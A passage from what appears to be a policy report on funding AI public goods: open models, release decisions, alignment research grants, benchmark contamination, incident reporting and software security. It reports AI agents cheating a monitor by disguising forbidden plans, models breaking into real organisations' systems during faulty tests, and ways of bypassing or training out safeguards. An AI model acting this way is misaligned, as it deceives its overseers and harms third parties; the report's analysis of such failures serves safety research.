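The last two rows matter most for safety research. If a model gives a dangerous answer, a researcher with the weights can study what happens inside the model as it answers. A researcher who also has the data can find the documents the model probably learned from, then retrain a small version without them to see if the behaviour disappears.

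*Position: If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) points out that Meta's licence for its Llama models restricts some uses and allows the company to revoke permission. A ministry that depends on a Llama model could therefore lose the legal right to use it, even though Meta cannot delete the ministry's copy.

### Apertus and OLMo

The two best-known families of fully released language models have different backers. Apertus comes from Switzerland's two federal technical universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the country's national supercomputing centre. OLMo comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle non-profit founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. In 2025 the NSF and the chip maker Nvidia together promised $152 million to an Ai2-led project to build open models for science.

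| | Apertus | OLMo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 8 and 70 billion | 7 and 32 billion |
| Training text | 15 trillion tokens in the first version | About 6 trillion tokens in OLMo 3 |
| Computing for the largest model | At least 6 million GPU-hours | About 1.4 million GPU-hours |
| Recent releases | 1.5 in July 2026, with 2.0 due in 2027 | OLMo 3 in November 2025 and 3.1 a month later |

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, give unusually full figures for the first version. The main training run of the 70-billion-parameter model took about 6 million GPU-hours, excluding failures and downtime. They estimate that repeating it would take 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU-hours including overheads, and use 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity. At $2 per GPU-hour, the computing would cost between $12 million and $18 million. The team did not pay this because the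 national centre granted it time on a public machine, though SATW's *Compliant by design* puts the electricity alone at more than a million Swiss francs. Ai2 estimated $2.75 million for its 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model at the same hourly price. None of these figures includes salaries, data preparation or earlier experiments.

How good the models are depends on the comparison. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that Apertus did better on multilingual tests than any other fully open model of its size, and sometimes better than models with only open weights. It was trained on text in 1,811 languages, about 40% of it not in English. An outside review, heise online's *Apertus tested*, notes that the training data included part of the Common Pile and concludes that the model could not compete with the best available. Ai2 claimed that OLMo 3's reasoning version came close to Alibaba's Qwen3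 model of the same size after training on about a sixth as much text. Developers' tests of their own models warrant some caution, but a full release makes the results easier to check.

Ibrahim (2026) reports in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that Apertus passed four million downloads in its first year but has weaknesses on important tasks. That averages about 330,000 downloads a month. Tan and colleagues found that OLMo 3's 7-billion-parameter model had 170,000 monthly downloads in January 2026, while one old Llama model of similar size had 6 million. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one company's servers may fetch the same file hundreds of times while another company downloads it once and serves thousands of people.

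Some Apertus users want local control and good coverage of a few languages, and can do without the best reasoning. DCOD's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes how the canton of Ticino runs Apertus on its own machines to translate sensitive government documents. Bajour, an online newspaper in Basel, uses it to search transcripts of the cantonal parliament for changes in politicians' positions. Artificialy, a company that builds AI systems for clients, told Swissinfo that it often prefers Apertus for translating sensitive documents or Switzerland's four national languages.

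### Paying for hosting and upkeep

After a model's release, someone still has to run it on expensive machines, fix faults and train it on newer text. The Apertus team told ti&m, a Swiss software company, that it planned to release a new version twice a year. Version 1.5 added images and audio and quadrupled the amount of text the model can take in at once. Blick's *Apertus 2.0* reports that thousands of GPUs are already training the next version.

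Tan and colleagues argue that public money should cover hosting, further training and data as well as the initial training run. They compare a published model to a library whose books are free but whose catalogue is so large that nobody can find anything without hiring a guide. Commercial developers also learn from millions of conversations with users, while an open model's conversations are scattered among the companies that host it, if anyone keeps them at all. Lumo, the chatbot of the Swiss company Proton, has offered a small remedy since September by letting users choose Apertus and share their conversations anonymously with its researchers.

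Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that build or promote public AI and would gain from the spending the paper recommends. But the paper does take objections seriously, including the objection that commercial hosting of open models already works. It replies that a company could stop hosting them whenever it changes its mind, and cites Alibaba's withdrawal of a free coding service in April 2026.

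That reply justifies a reserve more than it justifies a permanent subsidy for everyone. Hosting is a private good, and most users can pay for what they consume. A server with eight GPUs running all year uses about 70,000 GPU-hours, or $140,000 at $2 an hour. Fifty of them would cost $7 million a year, so two years of hosting would cost more than the main Apertus training run. More than ten providers already offer Apertus, so a ministry would mostly be paying for something that others sell. The money would be better spent on upkeep, which benefits every user of the model, and on free access for researchers who publish their results. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American service, provides this kind of access by letting researchers inspect the inside of large open models remotely.

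Open data and models can also earn an official label, "digital public good". An alliance of governments, UN agencies and charities awards it to open software, data, AI systems and other content that meet a standard for safeguards and for relevance to the UN's development goals. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), an assessment for the United Nations University and the Asian Development Bank, reports that no AI system has yet received the label under the standard. It treats openness as a matter of degree and recommends the Model Openness Framework, which grades a release by which of its parts the developer has published. It also recommends basing funding renewals on regular reports of results, since a label awarded at launch can't show whether anyone benefits later.

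That last recommendation is the most useful for a funder. The assessment relies mostly on opinions, from interviews and a survey of 37 people, but it takes little evidence to see that an open licence doesn't help a clinic without the computers to run the model. The label is less useful for deciding what to fund, because a model can be a public good in the economic sense and still fail a test of relevance to development.

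### When access to a private model ends

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic responded by switching both models off for all customers, including American ones. It understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but it considered the bypass minor.

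The interruption lasted nearly three weeks. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the government eased some restrictions on Mythos on 26 June and lifted the rest four days later, after Anthropic had promised to address the security risks. Anthropic then said it would restore access from 1 July. Customers could still use its older models throughout. Mondaq's legal note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls the restrictions the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. It warns that companies whose software calls a model automatically may not know everything that will stop working if they lose access.

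Imanol Schlag, who helps lead Apertus, cites the episode as a reason for Switzerland to have its own model. It is certainly a reason to have a model on one's own machines, but a company's open weights provide the same protection once a ministry has downloaded them, as long as the licence is sound. The case for training a new model rests on the longer-term risk that a company will stop publishing its weights and leave users with an ageing version. Until that looks likely, a government can get most of the protection by keeping copies of several good open models and practising switching to them once a year.

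### Whether a model behind the frontier is worth its cost

A public model that trails the best commercial ones can look like a waste of money. The computing time for Apertus would have been enough for 600 evaluation projects of 10,000 GPU-hours each. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European institutions, has access to more than 10 million GPU-hours, but Tan and colleagues describe its results so far as "unremarkable" beside several company models that anyone can download. They also think Europe's earlier efforts split public computing among so many national models that none had enough to reach the frontier.

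SATW, the Swiss academy of engineering sciences, accepts that Apertus is far behind its commercial rivals but values it for teaching students how to build a large model, which few universities can do, and for giving companies a base for their own applications. The benefit to companies is weak evidence for public funding, since they could use a better open-weight model as the base. The benefit to students is real, though they might learn nearly as much by building a much smaller model.

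The strongest case for providing open data and models is research that needs the training data. Scientists can't test whether leaving out certain documents makes a model safer if the developer won't disclose the training data. A public model for this research has to be good enough to show the behaviour under study, but it doesn't have to be the best. A national administration that must prove it has respected copyright and privacy also needs to know what went into the model. If neither reason applies, the public model has to beat the best downloadable alternative on the tasks people want it for, and a ministry can test that before spending anything.

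A country gains little by training a fifth fully open model of the same kind. Such a model is close to a best-shot good, one whose benefit depends on the best single effort. Joining OLMo or Apertus to add a language, or to repeat an experiment at a larger size, would therefore usually achieve more than starting a new model.

### When not to publish weights

The developer of a hosted model can watch for misuse, block a user, or withdraw the model if a new danger comes to light. Fable 5, for instance, sends certain questions about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model, and Anthropic keeps customer data for 30 days to investigate attacks on its safeguards. The developer of an open model can't do any of this with a copy that someone else is running, and a user can train out the model's refusals at little cost.

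The decision to release a model's weights should depend on how much danger they add to what attackers can already get. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argued that there was little evidence of such additional risk. That was a fair reading for the models of the time, but we can infer little from it about systems that can find and exploit software faults on their own. A public model adds very little risk if three stronger open models are already in circulation, whereas the first open model with a dangerous ability adds a lot. It is therefore easier to justify releasing a model that trails the field, but it is also harder to justify funding one.

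Because publication is irreversible, waiting can be worthwhile even when the danger is unlikely. Suppose that a model's release would bring benefits of $30 million, with a 1% chance that it would also help attackers cause $5 billion of damage they could not otherwise have caused. The expected damage is $50 million, so releasing it at once would lose $20 million on average. Suppose also that three months of testing would cost $1 million, reduce the benefits by $5 million through delay, and catch 80% of dangerous models without raising false alarms. The expected damage would fall to $10 million. The model would have a 99.2% chance of being released, so the expected benefit would be $25 million × 0.992, or $24.8 million. Subtracting the expected damage and the cost of the tests leaves an average gain of $13.8 million. The inputs are invented, and real estimates of the damage would be very rough,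 but the order of the steps matters more than the totals, because testing after publication would not have reduced the damage.

Open models often get limited testing before release. Tan and colleagues observe that they tend to be less safe than closed models, because testing and monitoring need steady money that volunteers and small institutes don't have. The Apertus team tested its model with prompts on subjects including weapons, medical disinformation and influence operations, and found nothing it thought justified delaying the release. Such testing is probably adequate for a model well behind the frontier. A stronger model needs testers who try to retrain it for harmful purposes, since attackers will do the same.

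A developer can also make the weights less dangerous. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models kept their other abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training meant to teach them the missing knowledge. They could still use such information when it was in the prompt, so the method would hinder an attacker with a search tool less. Only someone who controls the training data can use this method, which is a reason to train a new public model.

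A funder can release a model in stages. It can first offer the model through a hosted service, then give the weights to vetted researchers, and publish them when tests find no serious problems or when stronger open models mean that withholding them no longer matters. The grant agreement should specify in advance who decides and on what evidence, because a team that has spent two years building a model will find it hard not to release it. Data needs the same check, since a dataset of laboratory methods or patient records, like model weights, can't be recalled once published.

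### Choosing a dataset, an adapted model or a new model

A ministry that wants, say, better AI for a language with two million speakers can settle the matter in this order.

1. Collect 500 real tasks from the people who would use the system, keep half of them secret, and run the best downloadable models on them. If one is good enough, pay for access or staff training and publish the non-secret tasks.
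2. If none is, find out what they get wrong. When the cause is missing text, speech or facts, pay for a dataset, with permission from the people whose work or records it contains.
3. Use part of the dataset to adapt an open-weight model with a secure licence, then rerun the tasks, including the secret ones.
4. Train a new model only if the adapted one still fails, or if the purpose requires control over all the training data. Look first for an existing project to join, and set aside money for at least three years of upkeep.
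5. Before publishing anything, test what it would add to an attacker's abilities.

*Toward public interest AI* (Gimpel, 2024) also favours small models for particular tasks, partly because they can more easily meet the standard for digital public goods. Following the order above usually leads to such models too, because each step costs more than the one before and shows whether the next is needed.

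Suppose the best downloadable model completes 60% of the tasks. A $3 million dataset and $100,000 of adaptation raise that to 85%, and a new model costing another $15 million would reach 88%. The first 25 points cost about $124,000 each, and the last three cost $5 million each. The ministry should stop at the adapted model and publish the dataset, which other developers can use to improve their models at no further cost to the ministry.

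## Providing safety research, tests and incident information

A model that handles 85% of a ministry's tasks well may still help a user who wants to misuse it, or ignore an instruction in a way nobody has seen before. Identifying such failures takes research into how models go wrong, tests that detect them, a shared account of the evidence, and reports of what happens in use. All four are public goods once released, but they tend to fail for different reasons. Research stops when a programme closes, tests become less useful over time, shared accounts go out of date, and firms keep incidents to themselves.

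### The Alignment Project

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, launched a fund for it called the Alignment Project in July 2025, with just over £15 million. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* says the fund aims to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and to design systems that don't attempt them. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Its other backers include the Canadian and Australian safety institutes, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and several charities.

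UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers. Sixty won grants of £50,000 to £1 million, averaging about £450,000. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how incentives and memory shape what AI systems do. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on a training method with more predictable results.

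This variety makes sense for a best-shot good. If each of 60 projects had an independent 2% chance of a major advance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%. If all 60 relied on the same idea, they would mostly succeed or fail together, so the chance would be closer to 2%.

The applications also give a rough idea of the shortage. Funding the other 41 shortlisted projects at the average grant would have cost about £18 million. Some were presumably weak, and the reviewers' scores would show how much of that sum was worth spending.

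OpenAI contributed about a fifth of the money. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes the company as saying that it has no influence on which projects win, and that it gave because outside teams can test ideas that don't fit any one company's plans. That is a good reason to give, but applicants know that OpenAI can still decline to provide funding next time.

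Continuity is already a problem. In February AISI promised a new round for the summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* called a similar programme in 2026 unlikely, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants. Several of the people who ran the project, including AISI's chief scientist Geoffrey Irving, are leaving to found a research non-profit called Resolution. Any team that hired people in the hope of a second grant now has to look for other funding. A ministry copying the scheme should set aside money for the second round before it opens the first.

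### Choosing topics

A funder without alignment experts can start from *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). A committee of eight, including Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Lan Xue of Tsinghua University, drafted it for a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, and the participants commented over several rounds. It leaves out policy research and sorts technical research into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release.

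Within those areas, it identifies some topics of mutual interest, where developers would gain from sharing results even with competitors. Boeing and Airbus share safety information for this reason. In AI, these topics include ways to verify claims, standards for managing risk, and thresholds for acting on a risk.

Topics of mutual interest suit agreements between developers because nobody has to give up an advantage. But a funder also has to ask whether developers would pay for the work without help. The five laboratories in the earlier model were all willing to share test results, yet they bought only a fifth of the best amount. Public money therefore does most good on topics where developers would share the results but none would pay the full cost, such as checking whether a popular safeguard still works. Where developers would neither pay nor share, as with evidence that their own product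 is unsafe, an outside team that can publish without their permission needs to do the work.

### Inspect, and the upkeep of tests

AISI also created Inspect, free software for testing AI models, and released it in May 2024. *BenchMarker* (2026) describes the three parts of every Inspect test: the task (the questions), the solver (the system that answers them) and the scorer (the rule for marking the answers). A researcher can change one part and keep the other two. BenchMarker, for example, replaces the usual scorer with one that checks a multiple-choice test for leaked questions, shortcuts and bad wording.

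Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, told UK AISI that hundreds of users have contributed to the framework. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, has built its own testing platform on Inspect. The framework has become a shared standard, and it becomes more useful as more organisations adopt it.

The tests themselves are less well supported. Inspect Evals is a public collection of ready-made tests in nine categories, from coding to safeguards. The British and American government institutes use it, yet its maintainers have had to look for money on Manifund, a site where donors fund charitable projects. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025), a paper on Inspect Evals, reports that new tests come out quickly with no central place to find them, that judging their quality often takes an expert, and that poor documentation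 makes published results hard to reproduce.

A funder can make some of this work easier at almost no cost by requiring a common format for test results in its grant agreements, just as the journals required biologists to deposit their structures. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) offers a format that records the conditions behind each score, along with software that converts older results.

### Why published tests wear out

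Developers train models on text from the web, so the questions and answers of a test published there can end up in the training data. A model may then reproduce answers it couldn't have worked out. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test's problems without having seen them, but 30% of the problems were in its training data and it gets all of those right. It will score 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 100 = 72%. A better model that can solve 65% and was trained on none of them will score 65% and appear worse.

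The text of an open test is a public good, because one person can read it without taking anything from other readers. But training a model on the test makes it less useful to everyone, so the test is also partly like a common-pool resource.

Developers were still competing on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems, in February 2026, when OpenAI published an audit and said that the test no longer measured coding ability. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. A model could write correct code and still fail all of these problems, but it would pass if it remembered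 the expected solutions. Very high scores may therefore reflect memory as much as skill.

Instead of publishing everything, test makers can hold the questions back and run the test themselves, or publish new questions at regular intervals.

| | Open | Held back | Refreshed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can run it | Anyone | Only the holder | Anyone, after each release |
| Who can find faulty questions | Anyone | People the holder admits | Anyone, after each release |
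| How it fails | Models train on the questions | Questions leak, or errors go unnoticed | Money runs out, or new questions are harder or easier than old ones |
| Best use | Developing a safety method | Deciding whether to release a model | Following progress over time |

Keeping SWE-bench private would have slowed the memorising, but outsiders could not have found the faulty checks. Secrecy is also imperfect, because running a test through a developer's paid service sends the questions to the developer's computers. Whoever holds the test needs a promise that the developer won't keep the questions, or has to run the model somewhere else.

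A sensible compromise is to write 400 questions, publish a random half and keep the other half hidden. The model in the example would score about 72% on the published half and 60% on the hidden half. This gap would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so it is good evidence of a leak. The holder can then retire the published half, publish the hidden half and write 200 new questions to replace it. The budget should include the recurring cost of these new questions from the start.

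### The International AI Safety Report

Few ministries can read thousands of papers on AI risk, and it would be wasteful for all of them to try. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a shared review of what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them. Bengio chairs it and AISI runs the secretariat. According to the Singapore Consensus, 33 governments backed the first edition, published in January 2025. More than 100 experts worked on the second, published in February 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*.

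A panel nominated by governments and international bodies comments on drafts, but the chair and writers have the final say over the content. The report makes no policy recommendations. This probably helps governments that disagree about regulation support the same document, but it leaves each ministry to work out what to do.

The writers review evidence and do not run their own tests, so they depend on what developers and researchers disclose. A yearly report also goes out of date quickly. The February edition came out before Fable 5 existed and five months before Anthropic disclosed the break-ins described below. Short updates between editions help, like the two the team published in late 2025.

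Another weakness is that the field is small. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, helped to draft the Singapore Consensus and founded a non-profit that has an Alignment Project grant. His knowledge is a reason to involve him in all three, but a funder that relies on both documents is hearing from some of the same people twice. The funder should pay for a few reviewers from statistics, engineering or medicine who have no grants at stake.

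### Incident reports

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured security tests, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic later admitted in its analysis that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. It has since added a test that imitates the situation by giving the model a hacking exercise with a faulty setup and no permitted way to succeed. Other developers can now add a similar test before their own models break into a real system.

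To be useful in this way, a report has to let a stranger rebuild the situation. It should contain:

- the model and version, its instructions, and the tools and permissions it had
- a timeline of what it did, with the harm caused or narrowly avoided
- which safeguards were running, and whether each one worked
- how people noticed, and how long that took
- the suspected cause, what the developer has changed, and who else might have the same problem

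An incident report should also include how often the model had done the same task without trouble, because one failure in ten runs calls for a very different response from one in ten million.

Firms have good reasons to keep such reports to themselves. A published report may attract lawsuits, worry customers, draw a regulator's attention, or reveal weaknesses to attackers. Suppose that publishing a near miss would cost one of five developers $3 million and save each of the other four $1 million. The group would gain $1 million overall, but the developer that published would lose $3 million. A confidential channel might cut that loss to $200,000, but the developer would still gain nothing by reporting.

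American aviation dealt with both parts of this problem. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain on its way into Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. Another airline's crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake six weeks earlier, but only that airline's pilots had heard about it. The regulator started a reporting scheme the next year, then handed it to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA's staff remove the names before adding a report to the public database. The regulator also normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, which gives pilots a reason to report. These protections don't cover crimes or accidents.

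AI would need a different design than aviation, because removing names hides one pilot among hundreds of thousands but does little to hide one developer among five. A neutral body could combine several similar cases into a single lesson and publish it after a delay. It could also accept reports from engineers and customers, who are much more numerous than developers. The law should require serious harm to be reported to a regulator, as it does for aviation accidents, and software faults that attackers could reuse should go into existing vulnerability records. The confidential channel would then handle near misses. Officials should not use the number of reports it receives to judge whether AI is getting safer, since a rise in voluntary reports may only mean that more people trust the scheme.

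### Safety work that makes models more capable

Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety measures also advance an AI system's capabilities, while others need advanced capabilities to work. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers is the best-known example of the first kind. Resolution calls this today's primary alignment technique, but it also helped turn programs that continue a text into chatbots that companies can sell.

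Critics can therefore reasonably object that "safety" can become a label for work developers wanted anyway. One of the Alignment Project's own examples is a Stanford team that hopes to make training more predictable, which would help people steer a model towards safer behaviour. The team will also test whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance, but faster training helps careless developers as much as careful ones. The team may well deserve its grant, but only for its work on predictability.

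A funder can screen proposals with four checks.

1. Find out what would happen without the grant. UK AISI's *Grants* describes a smaller scheme, the Challenge Fund, which asks applicants for research that would not otherwise occur. If the result would help sell a product, a developer will probably pay for it.
2. Subtract the gain that a more capable model would bring by itself. Suppose that in the past each 10-point rise in general ability has come with an 8-point rise on a safety test. If a project raises general ability by 10 points and the safety score by 9, it has added only one point of safety.
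3. Name the reader who could do most harm with the result, and estimate what that person would gain beyond what is already public.
4. Settle before work starts who decides on publication.

The Challenge Fund's timetable suggests that screening need not be slow. AISI planned two to four weeks for a short first application, about two for the applicant to develop a full one with a staff researcher, and up to four for a decision. The fund pays monthly in arrears against milestones, which protects taxpayers but means a small institute must cover salaries before it is paid. An advance of two or three months would remove that problem.

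Most outputs can be free to everyone, including theory, failed experiments, testing software, proposed risk thresholds and the general finding that a safeguard doesn't work. Working attacks on a safeguard in use, or instructions for extracting dangerous knowledge from a model, should go first to the affected developers and a government institute, with a public version once the problem is fixed. Hidden test questions stay with the holder. Resolution plans to publish openly and quickly by default, subject to a review for harmful uses. A grant agreement could let the team publish if the reviewer raises no objection within 30 days. Otherwise a cautious reviewer could delay a paper indefinitely without giving a reason.

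### Automated research on ten alignment failures

AI systems can now do some of this research themselves. In April, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) presented an early attempt, in which Anthropic's model Claude looked for ways to use weak models to supervise stronger ones. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a larger study, followed in August. It covered ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), invented facts and leaks of private information.

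For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, wrote it up before seeing any result, and trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then scored the model on three to five public tests and posted the result where the other agents could read it. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use test questions, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

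The score measured how much a method closed the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The researchers combined the test scores with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score for uneven progress. Closing 80% of the gap on one test and 20% on another gives √(0.8 × 0.2), or 40%. If a method makes no progress on one of the tests, its combined score is zero.

Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had not seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In almost every case, models trained with them also did better than the untrained model in Petri, which tests models in simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour.

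The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human one for all seven, after about six hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. Each person had up to eight hours and could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so includes some luck. In its summary, Anthropic compares the 85% of the deception gap that the agents closed with 20% for people. But the 20% is an average across six people's methods, and the agents' lead over the best human proposal was much smaller.

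In a further trial, the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced these scores, and the comparison covers only the ten failures, so it doesn't show that 2,400 training examples can replace the rest of Anthropic's safety training.

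The monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most often an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, but some agents disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result. The monitor ran on Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, and may have missed other cases.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), writing at AISI before the August study, explain why that matters. They are concerned with tasks that lack a clear marking scheme and on which people's judgement is systematically wrong. An agent trained to win human approval will make fewer of the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are those they miss. Agents built on the same model are also likely to make the same mistakes.

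Shared mistakes can make a safety assessment unreliable even when each test in it is fairly good. If five tests each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time and their errors are independent, all five will miss it 0.2⁵ of the time, or about once in 3,000 cases. But if half of each test's misses come from one false assumption that all five share, they will all miss it at least 10% of the time, more than 300 times as often. Five reassuring results would look the same in either case.

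The two papers are compatible. Chen and colleagues chose failures that public tests can measure, and they say their results may not carry over to research that is harder to check. Irving and Jacob Pfau, who wrote the AISI paper with two others, are now co-founders of Resolution, which is investing heavily in automation but admits that this approach may not work in time.

### What to fund when ideas are cheap

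Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an agent at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid their researchers. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost $960. Training 150 models for half an hour each takes 75 GPU-hours, or $150 at the $2 an hour assumed earlier. A complete search therefore costs about $1,110, not counting the scoring. Having a researcher spend a 40-hour week checking each of the three best methods would cost $18,000, about sixteen times as much.

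A funder should therefore be less willing to pay for another idea about a failure that good tests already cover. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results. Reviewing the published literature did seem to help. Agents closed 29.4% of the gap on sycophancy with the review and 20.7% without it, though these figures come from single runs. Training against only one test produced methods that didn't carry over to other tests. Agents can hardly start on a failure that nobody can measure, so new and varied tests, especially hidden ones, become more valuable as agents improve.

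Computing power becomes scarcer too. Some failures may appear only when an agent works for days. If each trial took eight GPUs for three days instead of one GPU for half an hour, 150 trials would need 86,400 GPU-hours and cost about $173,000. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* encourages grantees to ask for larger computing budgets, and describes its $160 million for Resolution as its largest AI safety grant so far. Resolution gets a base of $108 million, and the rest depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. Making part of the grant conditional is sensible when nobody knows how much work agents will take over. Resolution expects developers to demand good security before sharing their strongest models, and a large organisation can spread the cost of that security over many projects. Small teams may need a shared secure facility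 to get the same access.

Of this work, independent checking is the least likely to get private funding, because a developer gains little by paying someone to find fault with its results. The checkers should use a different developer's model alongside human reviewers, and their pay shouldn't depend on what they find.

A funder can also measure how good the checkers are. Suppose it hides 20 known errors in a batch of research, and the checkers find 8 of them along with 10 real errors. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the checkers have caught 40% of them, so the batch had about 25 real errors and about 15 remain. If Bowkis and colleagues are right, real errors will be harder to find than planted ones, which makes 15 a low estimate.

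## Providing shared defences

Research and tests will not prevent every misuse or accident. When one happens, the damage depends partly on how good other people's defences are. Some of those defences protect people who never paid for them. A repair to widely used software helps everyone who installs it, and an early warning of a new virus is useful far beyond the city whose laboratory detected it.

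### One neglected component

Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to record events. In December 2021 its maintainers, a small group of volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation, had to repair a flaw that let outsiders take control of affected machines. Google counted more than 17,000 public Java packages that relied on Log4j, most of them indirectly through another package, so many companies didn't know they were using it. Writing the first fix took days, but getting it into every product that contained Log4j took far longer. An earlier security review might have been well worth its cost to the users as a group, but, as with the five laboratories' shared tests, no single company had much reason to pay for it.

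### Paying for maintenance

The German government set up what is now the Sovereign Tech Agency in 2022 to pay for this kind of work. By late 2024 it had put more than €23 million into about 60 open-source projects, an average of roughly €390,000 each. They included Log4j and FreeBSD, a free operating system that received €686,400. The agency commissions specific work, such as fixing old faults or improving tests, which makes it easier to see what the money bought. It also pays some maintainers directly, because much upkeep is too routine to write into a project plan.

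Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, is a private counterpart. It started in 2022 with $5 million from Microsoft and Google. Half of the original plan was to pay for staff and audits at a few critical projects, and the other half was to use automated tools to look for flaws in up to 10,000 more. Paying for staff is probably the better use of money now that finding flaws has become cheap. At the Python Software Foundation, for example, Alpha-Omega paid for a full-time security developer whose work helps everyone who installs Python packages.

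Companies have since promised much larger sums. IBM and Red Hat describe their Project Lightwell as a $5 billion effort with 20,000 engineers, and the security company Chainguard has committed $50 million and 100 engineers, according to TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk*. The repairs will be public goods if these engineers add them to the free version of the software. A ministry shouldn't count repairs that only customers get, because those are club goods and don't fill the gap.

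There is little evidence on how many flaws paid maintenance prevents. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* suggests starting with Scorecard, a free tool that rates projects on their security practices, such as whether they test code automatically. A funder could compare the ratings of funded projects with those of similar unfunded ones over several years. Better practices are only a proxy for fewer flaws, but a funder can measure them without waiting for another serious flaw like the one in Log4j.

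### The CVE list

Defenders also need to know which flaws other people have already found. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly known flaw a number that software makers, banks and scanning tools can all use to identify it. The American non-profit MITRE has run the list since 1999 with US government money.

On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract would run out the next day. The government extended it by eleven months at the last moment. Some members of the programme's board announced a foundation to take over the list, and the EU opened its own vulnerability database the following month. The list has continued past that extension, and by mid-November 2026 it had added about 95,000 entries for the year, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), compared with about 40,000 in the whole of 2024.

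The contract that nearly lapsed was worth about $29 million for a year, or about $725 per entry for 2024, and also covered some related work. The cost per entry is low because software makers do much of the work themselves. Several hundred of them, including curl, assign numbers to flaws in their own products.

The scare happened because the list relied on one payer. It would be better for several governments to share its cost and hold a year's budget in reserve. A second, separate list would be a poor remedy, since the value of the numbers comes from everyone using the same ones.

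The growth of the full list is now the bigger difficulty, because few organisations can act on 95,000 entries. Hackaday notes that only around 200 of them had been added to the American government's list of flaws that attackers are known to be using. A small water company can check 200 entries, so it may find the shorter list more useful.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran a two-year contest to test whether AI could both find and repair software flaws. Each team built a system that had to work without human help. The organisers planted flaws in copies of real open-source programs, so they knew the right answers. They gave more points for a working repair than for finding a flaw.

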